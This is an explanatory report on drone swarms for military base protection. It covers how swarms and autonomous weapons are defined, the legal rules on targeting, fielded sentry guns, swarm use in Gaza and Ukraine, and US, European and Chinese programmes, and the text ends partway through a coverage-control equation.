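# Drone swarms for military surveillance and protection, and the rules for autonomous weapons

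## What a protective drone swarm is and when it becomes an autonomous weapon

A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another, so one person can direct the group instead of controlling each aircraft. Armed forces want swarms for uses including perimeter protection, which means watching and defending a border or the edge of a base or other site. A protective swarm may only patrol a fence with cameras. It may also jam hostile drones' radio links, ram those drones, or fire on people who cut through the fence.

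An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The term depends on who or what picks the target, whereas "swarm" refers to how drones work with one another. A swarm of camera drones is therefore not a weapon, while a single armed drone can be an autonomous weapon. The Israeli Harpy, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, was arguably one, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

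### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Whether a group of drones is a swarm usually depends on whether they communicate with one another. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, Kallenborn (2020) counts drones as a swarm only if they share an objective and change their behaviour in response to one another's transmissions, without a human command. Drones miles apart still form one swarm if data from one changes what the others do. If people coordinate every movement, either live or by loading routes beforehand, Kallenborn calls the group "drones en masse".

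Suppose ten drones each patrol a tenth of a fence line on pre-programmed routes, and one loses power. Its section goes unwatched until a person notices and reassigns the others. In a swarm, the neighbouring drones detect the missing signal and extend their own routes to cover the gap, an ability Kallenborn lists as "self-healing". This coordination also creates a weakness that drones have only if they communicate with each other, because an enemy can disrupt the links between them or exploit flaws in the algorithm that coordinates them.

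*The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) classifies swarm coordination by where the planning happens. In a centralised swarm, one leader commands every drone, or orders pass down through layers. Operators can plan its behaviour in advance fairly easily, but losing the leader cripples it. In a decentralised swarm, the drones divide the work by something like a vote or an auction, or each drone reacts to its neighbours and a pattern emerges without an overall plan. Such a swarm needs less radio bandwidth and has no single point of failure, but its behaviour is harder to predict. Many roboticists would not call the centralised kind a swarm, which is part of the reason people disagree about whether swarms exist.

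"Swarming" also refers to a much older tactic of striking one point from all directions, which Mongol horse archers used in the 12th and 13th centuries. A drone swarm is suited to this tactic but does not have to use it.

### Whether swarms exist yet

The best-known sceptical statement on drone swarms is Verbruggen (2021), *Drone swarms*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 3 February 2021 after press reports of swarms in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. It argued that no drone swarm had yet flown in battle. The formations in the news followed pre-programmed routes or had a pilot for each aircraft, and the drones neither communicated with each other nor adapted to their surroundings. They were at best "proto-swarms". A Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy, widely reported as a swarm, used remotely controlled drones that arrived together. In a US test in December 2020, two weapons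 with swarming software chose among pre-set plays, and the wrong target was hit.

Kallenborn used the drone show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, which featured a flying dove and a snowboarder, as an example of what a swarm can do. The following year, Verbruggen wrote that those drones flew set patterns and did not interact. If so, the show does not meet Kallenborn's own test for a swarm and should be classed as drones en masse.

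Five years later, the sceptical case needs qualifying. Software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian-US company, has flown more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, though that figure may include missions without swarms. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes as routine a practice in which an operator marks an area and the drones determine the timing and method of the strike among themselves. Drones that coordinate in this way meet Kallenborn's definition of a swarm.

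Others in the field are more sceptical. In *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, a 2026 Agence France-Presse report carried by eNCA, the head of Ukraine's military AI centre said swarms were "in the testing phase", and the head of a rival drone-autonomy firm called them "totally overhyped". *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes current technology as "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" rather than as swarming, and reports that swarms have not been used on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. It also notes that a 2007 study predicted one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, whereas the figure today is about 100.

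Much of the disagreement is over how strictly to define a swarm. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Swarmer's co-founder Serhii Kupriienko uses a strict definition, in which every drone must hold full information about all the others and the group must work without a leader. Small groups that can coordinate a strike probably exist already, but large leaderless ones have not appeared in combat. For perimeter protection, a looser definition is more useful, because the problem of control begins as soon as the operator stops commanding each aircraft, however the drones coordinate.

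### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon. In practice, people mostly rely on two texts, whose definitions seem to match at first reading.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though its software may still find, track and rank targets and steer the final approach. These definitions are from the January 2023 text. In June 2026 the President ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

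The other definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, and describes how it does so. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect heat, movement, shape, weight or a radio signal, and it strikes when these match a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, and may never know, exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

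Landmines show how the two definitions differ. A soldier buries a mine and leaves, and weeks later a weight on the pressure plate sets it off. That fits the ICRC's description exactly, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, with no artificial intelligence required. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines from its scope in its opening pages, although its glossary definition might seem to fit them too. The disagreement is therefore less about wording than about what each body wants the definition to cover. The ICRC wants to describe a general way of applying force, including with old devices, whereas the Pentagon is setting procedures for a class of weapons it means to develop.

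Both definitions exclude many kinds of automation. A drone is not an autonomous weapon merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen.

It is hard to define what counts as choosing a target. Under the directive, "a particular formation of enemy tanks" is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, the directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. The same question would arise if an operator defending a base marked twelve incoming drones as targets, they split up behind a ridge, and the interceptors detected fourteen on the other side.

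### In, on and out of the loop

Much public debate uses a simpler scheme, which Human Rights Watch set out in 2012. It describes the human's position relative to a "loop" of selecting and striking targets.

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a human command, in the definition that DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and strikes under the eye of an operator who can override it.
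- With a human *out of* the loop, it does so, in the words of Human Rights Watch, "without any human input or interaction".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these to the Pentagon's terms: a weapon with a human in the loop is semi-autonomous, one with a human on the loop is operator-supervised, and one with a human out of the loop is fully autonomous. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) noted that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" includes the supervised kind. A swarm that can fire without being told to is therefore an autonomous weapon, even if an attentive operator can stop it. Human Rights Watch also treats a supervised weapon as fully autonomous when the supervision is too limited to matter.

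Whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop depends on orders as much as engineering. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out the whole mission alone. But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on every engagement. That procedure puts the operator in the loop, and nobody could tell from inspecting the drone which procedure was in force.

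The scheme is based on the broader idea of human control, which is people's ability to understand, direct, limit and stop a weapon's use of force. States disagree on how much human control to require and what to call it. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not involve manual control of the weapon.

### The basic rules of war and the CCW

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as to any others. Three of its rules recur throughout the subject:

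- *Distinction*: attackers must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- *Proportionality*: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- *Precautions in attack*: those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

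A swarm used only for defence is still subject to the rules on attacks. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy, "whether in offence or in defence", so a swarm that shoots at raiders inside its own perimeter is carrying out attacks in the legal sense. The ICRC concludes that, because nobody intervenes after activation, the commander must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period of its use. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm whose behaviour emerges from machine learning, and considers such a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

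States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members work by consensus, and their expert group has drafted a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. In the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), such a system can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks, and it still fits the description if a person set the target parameters beforehand. According to a UN transcript of one of the group's sessions, this means a system is covered even if the operator names only a class of targets and the system picks objects within it. The Pentagon's glossary supports the same conclusion. A base commander who orders interceptors to stop "any attack drone inside this area" has set limits but has not selected a target.

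### Four cases at one air base

A protective drone swarm might guard an air base with a runway, a fuel store and a fence, and a public road along one side. One operator in the control room oversees the swarm. Its work has four steps: watching the area, identifying what is there, deciding whether to engage it, and using force. The ICRC objects to saying that machines make decisions, because a person always decides to launch the weapon. Here, "deciding" means only selecting a particular target to engage.

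| Case | Watching | Identifying | Deciding | Using force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed patrol | Software | Software suggests, a guard confirms | People | People, if anyone |
| Jamming of drones | Software | Software | Software, with an operator able to stop it | Automatic radio interference |
| Interception of drones | Software | Software | Software, with an operator able to stop it | Automatic collision or shot |
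| Force against people or crewed vehicles | Software | Software | Software, with or without supervision | Automatic weapon fire |

The last three rows show the autonomous version of each case. If the operator must first select each target or specific group of targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous and the "deciding" column would read "operator".

**Unarmed patrol.** A thermal camera picks up a figure at the fence. The nearest drone moves in, the others nearby spread out to cover its section, and the image appears on a guard's screen with the label "person, possible intruder". The guard sends a patrol car. This swarm is not an autonomous weapon under either definition, and the Pentagon's directive expressly excludes unarmed platforms. But as Verbruggen observed, surveillance swarms can supply the information that leads to a deadly engagement. For example, a guard who trusts a wrong label may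 shoot someone walking home.

**Jamming of drones.** A small quadcopter crosses the road towards the runway. The swarm's software classifies it as hostile, and three drones surround it and transmit noise on its control frequency until it loses contact with its pilot. The Department of Defense's directive covers such "non-kinetic" force, meaning force without physical impact, but applies lighter approval rules when the force is also non-lethal and the target is materiel (objects, not people). It is less clear whether the swarm is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because that depends on whether radio interference counts as applying force.

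**Interception of drones.** Thirty attack drones approach from several directions. Some can find their targets without a radio link, so jamming cannot stop them all. This is a saturation attack, which uses more weapons at once than the defence can handle one by one. The protective swarm divides the targets among its interceptor drones, which are built to stop other drones in flight. They steer into the attackers while an operator watches, ready to abort. The swarm is now an autonomous weapon by both definitions, though this use is close to long-standing practice, since navies already rely on supervised automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles. This case assumes that the targets are uncrewed. If the software misclassifies an approaching medical helicopter as a large drone and the swarm attacks it, the swarm has used force against people, even if its operators intended to stop only drones.

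**Force against people or crewed vehicles.** A pickup truck breaks through the gate, and two people jump out and run towards the parked aircraft. Armed drones match the truck and the runners to a target profile and open fire. This is mechanically similar to intercepting a drone but legally very different, because an attack drone remains a military objective from activation to impact, and a person may not. One of the runners may drop a rifle and surrender, or may be a civilian mechanic running for cover. The ICRC considers it difficult, if not impossible, for a pre-programmed profile to account for such changes.

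## Sentry guns and protective swarms in service and on trial

Ships, towers and vehicles carry weapons that can shoot at a missile, or at a person crossing a fence, without waiting for an order. Armed forces have used some of these weapons for decades. Drone swarms that protect a site are much newer, and most of the public evidence about them comes from requests to industry and brief accounts of demonstrations. Armed forces have already used swarms in combat in Gaza and Ukraine, but to search for or attack targets on the enemy's side of the line.

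### Close-in guns on ships and bases

The Phalanx is an American radar-guided gun that fires at missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship. A land version protects bases. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explains how the gun picks its targets. Its radar tracks an object, and the software checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed is within a set range, which the crew can adjust. The gun engages only objects that meet all three conditions.

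None of these checks identifies the object. Many longer-range air-defence systems send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer, but close-in guns seldom have this equipment. Crews can instead load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to define zones where the software can safely fire. These checks suit the open sea, where hardly anything except a missile flies straight at a warship at a missile's speed. A quadcopter hovering beside a runway would pass none of the three, so a swarm guarding an air base needs another way to recognise its targets.

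SIPRI found little public information about the orders crews follow when they operate these guns. It assumes that the guns normally run with a human on the loop, because they are the last line of defence. A commander switches the gun on, and an operator watches and can abort. With longer-range systems such as the Patriot, operators may have to approve each launch or may only supervise, depending on the threat. The Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. At least 89 countries had some kind of automatic air defence by 2017.

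A human decision is not always the safer one. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis combat system on the US warship Vincennes correctly showed that an approaching airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a combat aircraft descending towards them and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

Close-in guns at sea can also engage fast attack boats, which carry crews. Users can therefore switch the same weapon from intercepting objects to attacking crewed vehicles by changing the kind of target. According to SIPRI, such guns have a narrower role on land mainly because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is greater there.

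Tanks carry protective weapons with even less human involvement. An active protection system detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile and fires at it. All 17 models in the survey do so without human approval because there is no time to get it. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. If the reaction time is half a millisecond, that distance falls to about 10 metres. The tank's crew can switch the system off. On an uncrewed vehicle, Israel's Trophy system reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. A protective swarm that followed the same rule would stop working whenever an attacker jammed its links.

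### Sentry guns on the Korean and Gaza borders

Sentry guns are closer to the fourth case, force against people. They are turrets that detect and track anyone who enters a watched area. SIPRI found only three models: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech. All three detect body heat and movement but cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

Samsung developed the SGR-A1 for the border with North Korea. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, describes a machine gun with a range of 800 metres, and cameras and sensors that can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile at night. It can issue a spoken warning and recognise raised hands as surrender. According to the same essay, Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any human in the demilitarised zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas as an enemy, since no civilians live there. Like the Phalanx, it relies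 on an assumption about the place to identify targets. It would misidentify a defector walking south as an enemy unless the defector's hands were up and the software detected them.

Accounts differ on whether the SGR-A1 can fire by itself. The leader of the Samsung team that built it said in 2007 that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot, which Velez-Green takes to imply that the robot could make it. That is weak evidence, because an engineer might say the same about a gun that cannot fire without a human. Velez-Green also cites a report for the US Office of Naval Research that describes an autonomous function. Samsung denied having built one, and its spokesperson said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". The company said a person has to use a key before pressing the fire button. SIPRI accepts that account and adds that each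 gun reportedly needed an operator and a commander.

It is also unclear where the gun served. Velez-Green repeats reports that the army tested it in the DMZ in 2010 and that several units were operating by 2015. SIPRI says South Korea never fielded the gun there because the 1953 armistice bans weapons in the zone. It says South Korea used the gun only experimentally in Iraq and Afghanistan and had retired it by 2017. Yet one source it cites for those trials is a 2010 news report headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". The Los Angeles Times article *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) also lists South Korea among the users of remote-controlled guns, "along the border with North Korea". Guns just south of the zone would fit most of these accounts, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

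The history of the Super aEgis II is clearer. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to detect, warn and shoot without human help. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a choice of modes. In the most restrictive mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. The other modes allow it to fire with or without supervision. DODAAM reported that every customer had chosen the most restrictive mode, but this is the manufacturer's own claim and is about a decade old, and a customer can change the setting without outsiders noticing. The gun guards air bases and other sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which makes it the nearest fixed equivalent of an armed swarm at an air base.

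Humans have a more definite role in operating Israel's guns on the Gaza border. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes Sentry Tech as a network of 7.62-millimetre machine guns on towers along the fence, which observers activate from a command centre. The system alerts an operator to a person in the watched area. The operator takes control, can speak to the person through equipment on the tower, and decides whether to fire. At one post near Nahal Oz, soldiers worked the camera and gun from a windowless room a couple of miles away, according to Michigan Public (2016).

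On 7 October 2023 Hamas sent drones with explosives against the fence's cameras, communications and remote-controlled guns, as Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. The fence had cost $1 billion, and drones of the type Hamas used sold for as little as $6,500. Remote control kept a person in charge of every shot, but it also made the guns useless once they lost their cameras or communication links.

Human control of a weapon does not guarantee restraint either. In The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel* (2026), the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights counts 23 cranes with machine guns and cameras inside Gaza, some of them remotely controlled. It accuses Israel of using them to fire on civilian areas, killing and injuring people. Unicef, the UN children's agency, reported that a shot from a crane-mounted gun hit a 12-year-old girl in her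 tent. The article includes no Israeli response. If the allegations are right, the people who fired or gave the orders are at fault, and a rule requiring only human control would not have prevented the harm.

### Gaza, May 2021

In May 2021, Israel used what its own officers called drone swarms in battle, three months after Verbruggen argued that no swarm had yet flown in one. During the 11-day conflict, Palestinian armed groups fired more than 4,000 rockets and mortar shells from Gaza, many from buried launchers. The Times of Israel's *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021) reports that the Israeli army sent small groups of quadcopters over southern Gaza to find the launch sites. Each drone watched its own patch of land, and when one detected a launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the source.

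A company of the Paratroopers Brigade flew the drones, which came from the Israeli firm Elbit Systems. The unit had been a mortar support company before the army converted it to drones, according to the trade site Defense Update. A command network combined the drones' images with other intelligence, and the company's command post assessed the targets and chose which to strike. The whole sequence, including a damage check afterwards, took minutes. The company's commander counted more than 30 sorties. Reports that the sorties led to strikes on dozens of targets also come from the Israeli side, and the dates in Defense Update's account do not match those in other reports.

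In Defense One's *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone*, Kallenborn called this the first combat use of a "true drone swarm", though a small and fairly simple one whose drones seem to have coordinated their searches. He found no sign that they decided whom to kill, and thought a treaty banning autonomous weapons would probably not have covered them. The Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar doubted that it was the first such attack anywhere, but considered it one of the first that Israel had officially acknowledged.

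The published details only partly support Kallenborn's label. The Times of Israel describes the drones as communicating with each other, but his definition requires one drone's discovery to change the movements of the rest, and no public account describes how that happened. People chose what to strike, while the unarmed drones patrolled and supplied targets to mortars and other weapons.

### Ukraine's small swarms

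Ukraine has used swarm software far more often, usually with very few drones. *AI-powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, describes a common mission in which a reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a Russian trench. A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that he usually flew three drones together and that other units had flown up to eight. Swarmer, which makes the software, had tested it with 25, and Firstpost reported that the company was preparing trials with more than 100. Ukrainian forces first used the technology to lay mines.

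The drones divide the work among themselves. One scouts ahead, identifies the target and plots a route, and the others work out when to release their bombs, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). The drones also decide which one strikes first, and adjust if one runs low on battery. The software cuts the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. A typical group has three drones, so this is still one person per drone, and the advantage of having one person direct many aircraft would only appear with larger groups.

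Swarmer's software has flown more than 100,000 missions in total, far more than its documented swarm flights. Neither that total nor the earlier count of more than 70,000 that Kupriienko gave to Defense One (2025) separates swarms from single drones. The officer in the Wall Street Journal report said his unit had used swarms a little over 100 times. Reaching 70,000 at that rate would take about 700 units, so most of the total probably comes from simpler uses.

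Descriptions of the human role conflict. Fink and Westlake, who work on such systems themselves, describe in *NATO Drones* (2026) an operator who studies the drones' images, confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. Kupriienko also left the choice of target to a person: "You set the target and the drones do the rest". But in Ukrainska Pravda's account a drone identifies the target, and according to other reports the operator marks only an area. Under the US definitions, the swarm is a semi-autonomous weapon if a person chooses the target and an autonomous one if the drones do. Different units may well work in different ways.

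The Ukrainian record shows that a few drones can divide tasks among themselves in combat, often under heavy jamming. The reported missions are attacks on soldiers, equipment and infrastructure, so they don't show that drones can protect a perimeter. Defending a base would be harder, because the enemy chooses the time and direction of the attack and the defenders have to react.

### Drones over American bases

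In the United States, interest in protective swarms has grown along with reports of drones over military sites. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) reports one to two incursions a day at US military installations. The figure comes from Cory Siskind, who heads a company that sells drone-tracking software to the Air Force and who attributed it to the commander of US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending US territory. According to Siskind, the commander could not tell whether incursions were increasing or more sensors were detecting them. The exact numbers remain largely classified.

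Stopping most of these drones would not require a swarm. The Air Force command that moves troops and cargo wants software to sort drone pilots into "careless, clueless, or criminal", and the first two groups need only a phone call or a police visit. In a US war game in March 2025, more than 100 participants from 30 agencies worked through drone attacks on military sites. More interceptors would not fix one of the main weaknesses they found, which, according to The Cipher Brief, was a lack of clear rules on when to use force across nearly 500 installations.

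Wartime attacks make a stronger case for swarms, since large aircraft parked in the open are easy targets for a saturation attack. In June 2025 Ukraine's Operation Spider Web sent more than 100 drones against Russian air bases. People still directed the drones closely. A month later the commander of Ukraine's drone forces warned NATO officers that his crews could turn one of the alliance's bases into "another Pearl Harbor" in 15 minutes from 10 kilometres away. During the recent war with Iran, Iranian strikes destroyed or damaged American tankers and radar aircraft parked at bases in the Persian Gulf.

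### American demonstrations in 2026

US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American military operations on most of the continent, has tested a protective drone swarm in a project called CURTAIN CALL. *AFRICOM explores drone swarm technology to counter emerging threats* (Weiler, 2026) describes a system that launches a coordinated group of drones as a shield against incoming attacks. The project combines drones and sensors already on the market, which should make the system cheaper than a purpose-built one. A fund run by the Pentagon's Joint Staff supports the project.

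The command announced the first field demonstration on 24 February 2026. Engineers used it to work on technical problems before a more complex trial in Africa. The officer in charge of science and technology said the purpose was "to expose system realities early". The command reported finding strengths and limitations but did not identify them. It also did not publish the number of drones, the place, how the drones would stop an attacker, or the operator's part in the decision. The demonstration therefore shows that a military command has flown a protective swarm, or at least a prototype, but provides very little evidence of how well it worked.

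Even less is public about a demonstration on 5 June 2026 at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina. The Battle Lab of Air Forces Central, the US air command for the Middle East, prepared a swarm of small drones there to show that friendly drones could "locate, identify and neutralize" unauthorised ones near a base. *AFCENT Battle Lab Demonstrates Drone Defense Capabilities* (2026), the U.S. Air Force photo caption from which this account comes, gives the purpose but no results. "Neutralize" could mean jamming, ramming or shooting.

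The lab's three permanent staff and four rotating software engineers print and assemble their own drones, according to Jenne's *AFCENT Battle Lab paves way for drone-on-drone defense*. One design is shaped like a rocket for speed, and a replacement printed frame costs $3. The lab's senior enlisted leader said they were satisfied with "80 percent failure and 20 percent success". That is a sensible way to learn when drones are so cheap to repair, but equipment demonstrated by such a lab is still far from something a base commander could rely on.

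A larger Air Force effort focuses less on swarms. The Point Defense Battle Lab, led by a wing at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, planned to hold at least one counter-drone exercise every month in 2026 and to produce standard procedures for all Air Force bases in the United States by the end of the year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Battle Lab’ to Produce SOPs for Air Base Counter-Drone Defense*, the lab asked companies for equipment that up to four people could set up within two hours and sensors that could classify a drone automatically. It also asked for autonomous interceptor drones, guided rockets, guns, lasers and microwave weapons. The lab expected bases to need several of these at once, so a swarm might become one layer of a defence that also includes weapons on the ground.

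### The Air Force request for swarms from cargo aircraft

The most ambitious American proposal is so far only a request. In September 2026 the Air Force asked small companies to turn cargo planes into launch platforms for drone swarms, with a deadline of 21 October. The planes would carry the drones to a base and release them to guard the site and the aircraft parked there. Defense News describes three missions for the equipment: high-altitude reconnaissance, protection of transport planes in contested airspace, and protection of forward bases.

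The bidders' main task is to write software that handles both the launch and the patrol. After leaving the aircraft, the drones must form a coordinated flight pattern and then carry out a "perimeter defense monitoring route" without human steering. Bidders must show that the swarm can "autonomously monitor and defend" a set perimeter using the drones' visual and thermal cameras. They must also replace commercial radio links with encrypted military ones so that an enemy cannot easily take control of the swarm.

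The request is part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which normally funds projects in stages. Companies study feasibility in Phase I, build and demonstrate a prototype in Phase II, and look for military or commercial customers in Phase III. The Air Force is skipping Phase I for this request because it believes the private sector has already proved the basic merit of using artificial intelligence to coordinate several drones.

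This reasoning is stronger for patrols than for defence. Flying a group of drones around a fence goes only slightly beyond what companies have already shown, but stopping an attack is much harder. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the components of military swarms existed but that "none of it has really come together yet". He also thought a swarm would be easier to use at a static place such as an airfield than in a moving battle. The US Army's *Asymmetric Collaborative Counter Swarm* (2026) requests software that would let small drones defend an area against a larger enemy swarm, with each drone running its own share of the planning. The Army is starting cautiously, with a feasibility study of up to six months and $300,000.

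It is unclear what "defend" means in the Air Force request. The passages Defense News quotes mention cameras and a monitoring route, but no jammer, interceptor or gun, and they do not identify who would authorise force. They suggest an unarmed patrol that warns the base's guards. But the magazine's summary describes the drones as defending bases "from attack", and protecting a transport plane in flight would require more than a camera. A later contract could add interceptors to the same aircraft and software, and the swarm would then be an autonomous weapon if nobody had to approve each engagement.

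Most of the possible later uses are civilian. The Air Force suggests that the National Guard could drop a swarm over a disaster area to look for survivors, and that government scientists could send one into a hurricane. It also mentions commercial search and rescue, and "persistent, autonomous border surveillance", which would mainly be surveillance of civilians.

Another U.S. Air Force request, *Low-Cost, Phased Array Antennas for Collaborative Jamming in sUAS Swarms*, comes closest to the jamming case. It is for small drones that jam signals together. A phased-array antenna steers a radio beam electronically, so several drones could direct interference at one target without jamming the whole area. The suggested uses include "disrupting illegal drone activity", but the request covers communication signals in general. According to AFWERX (2026), the Air Force's innovation office, companies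 could apply between 6 May and 3 June. The office's list for the same period also included a ground-launched vehicle for electronic warfare swarms.

### Europe's drone wall and China's drone carrier

Europe's best-known plan is the "drone wall". In May 2024 six countries on NATO's north-eastern edge, from Norway to Poland, announced that they would use drones and other technology to watch their borders and stop smuggling and hostile acts. After Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, the idea became an EU project with more emphasis on air defence. In its defence roadmap of October 2025, the European Commission renamed it the European Drone Defence Initiative, with a first capability due by the end of 2026 and full operation a year later. The plan would connect national sensors, jammers and interceptors, which could include swarms, rather than create a continuous line of drones.

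Some possible parts of a protective swarm already exist. The German company Alpine Eagle has built Sentinel, which sends a swarm of drones against other drones, and the German armed forces have tested it, as The Cipher Brief reports. It has also been tested in Ukraine against small piloted attack drones. Poland has deployed SKYctrl, whose drones carry no explosives and stop other drones by colliding with them. In January 2025, Sweden announced software from the defence company Saab that would let soldiers control 100 drones at once, though not specifically for protection. None of these descriptions covers whether an operator must approve each collision or attack.

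China's closest counterpart to the American cargo-aircraft idea is the Jiu Tian, a large uncrewed aircraft unveiled at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. It weighs about 10 tonnes, and Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes it as a "mothership" meant to release 100 smaller drones at high altitude. Reports give it a range of more than 4,000 miles and describe it as a means of attack. The US Air Force describes a similar combination of carrier and swarm as base security, so it is hard to infer the purpose from the aircraft alone.

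Chinese forces are also buying counter-drone defences. The Cipher Brief counted 87 procurement notices for this technology from them or other state buyers in 2022, 122 in 2023 and 205 in 2024. In a 2022 test, Chinese drones flew as a group through a bamboo forest, where nobody was trying to jam or shoot them. These reports do not describe a Chinese swarm guarding a base, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because China publishes far less about its trials than the United States does.

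### Status and human role of each system

For fixed guns and tank defences, the third column gives the case that a swarm doing the same job would fall under.

| System | Status | Closest case | Public information on the human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx and similar guns | In service | Interception; at sea also crewed boats | A commander activates the gun; an operator probably supervises and can abort |
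| Tank protection systems | In service | Interception | The crew can switch it off but cannot approve each shot |
| SGR-A1 | Retired by 2017; where it served is disputed | Force against people | The maker says a person must fire; other reports describe an autonomous mode |
| Super aEgis II | In service at the last detailed report, in 2017 | Force against people | The maker says all customers require a human command |
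| Sentry Tech | In service on the Gaza border before the 2023 attack | Force against people | Soldiers take control and fire remotely |
| Elbit drones in Gaza | Combat use, 2021 | Unarmed patrol that supplied targets to other weapons | A company command post assessed and selected targets |
| Swarmer software | Combat use in Ukraine | Force against people or crewed vehicles | Developers say an operator confirms each target; some reports describe drones finding targets in a marked area |
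| CURTAIN CALL | Demonstration, with a larger one planned | Probably interception | None in AFRICOM's account |
| Air Forces Central swarm | Demonstration | Patrol, with jamming or interception | None in the Air Force's caption |
| Swarm from cargo aircraft | Request | Patrol; the meaning of "defend" is unclear | No authority for force specified in the published extracts |
| Collaborative jamming drones | Request | Jamming | Not specified in the published extract |
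| Army counter-swarm software | Request | Interception or jamming | Not specified in the published summary |
| Sentinel | Tested in Germany and Ukraine | Interception | Not described |
| SKYctrl | Deployed in Poland | Interception, by single drones or groups | Not described |
| European drone wall | Plan | Patrol, jamming and interception | Depends on the equipment and orders of each country |
| Jiu Tian | Unveiled in 2024 | None; reports describe an attack carrier | Not described |

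## How a swarm patrols and watches an area

To watch a perimeter, a swarm has to divide up the ground, give each drone a job, keep the drones moving, replace those with low batteries, combine what they detect, and alert someone when necessary. Engineers have published methods for each step, though nearly all the tests described here are simulations. They have made more progress on coordination than on battery life and false alarms, which are harder problems.

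### Dividing the ground

*Coverage control for mobile sensing networks* (Cortés, Martínez and colleagues, 2002) sets out the standard way to spread robots over an area. Each drone is assigned the points nearer to it than to any other drone, and moves towards the weighted centre of that region. The weights reflect importance, so a fuel store might count ten times as much as an empty field.

In symbols, pᵢ is the position of drone i, Vᵢ is the region of points nearest to it, and φ(q) is the importance of a point q. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

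H = Σᵢ ∫_Vᵢ ‖q − pᵢ‖² φ(q) dq

The sum adds up the squared distance from every point to its nearest drone, weighted by importance. Squared distance stands in for the loss of image quality with range. For a given region, the best position is the weighted centre:

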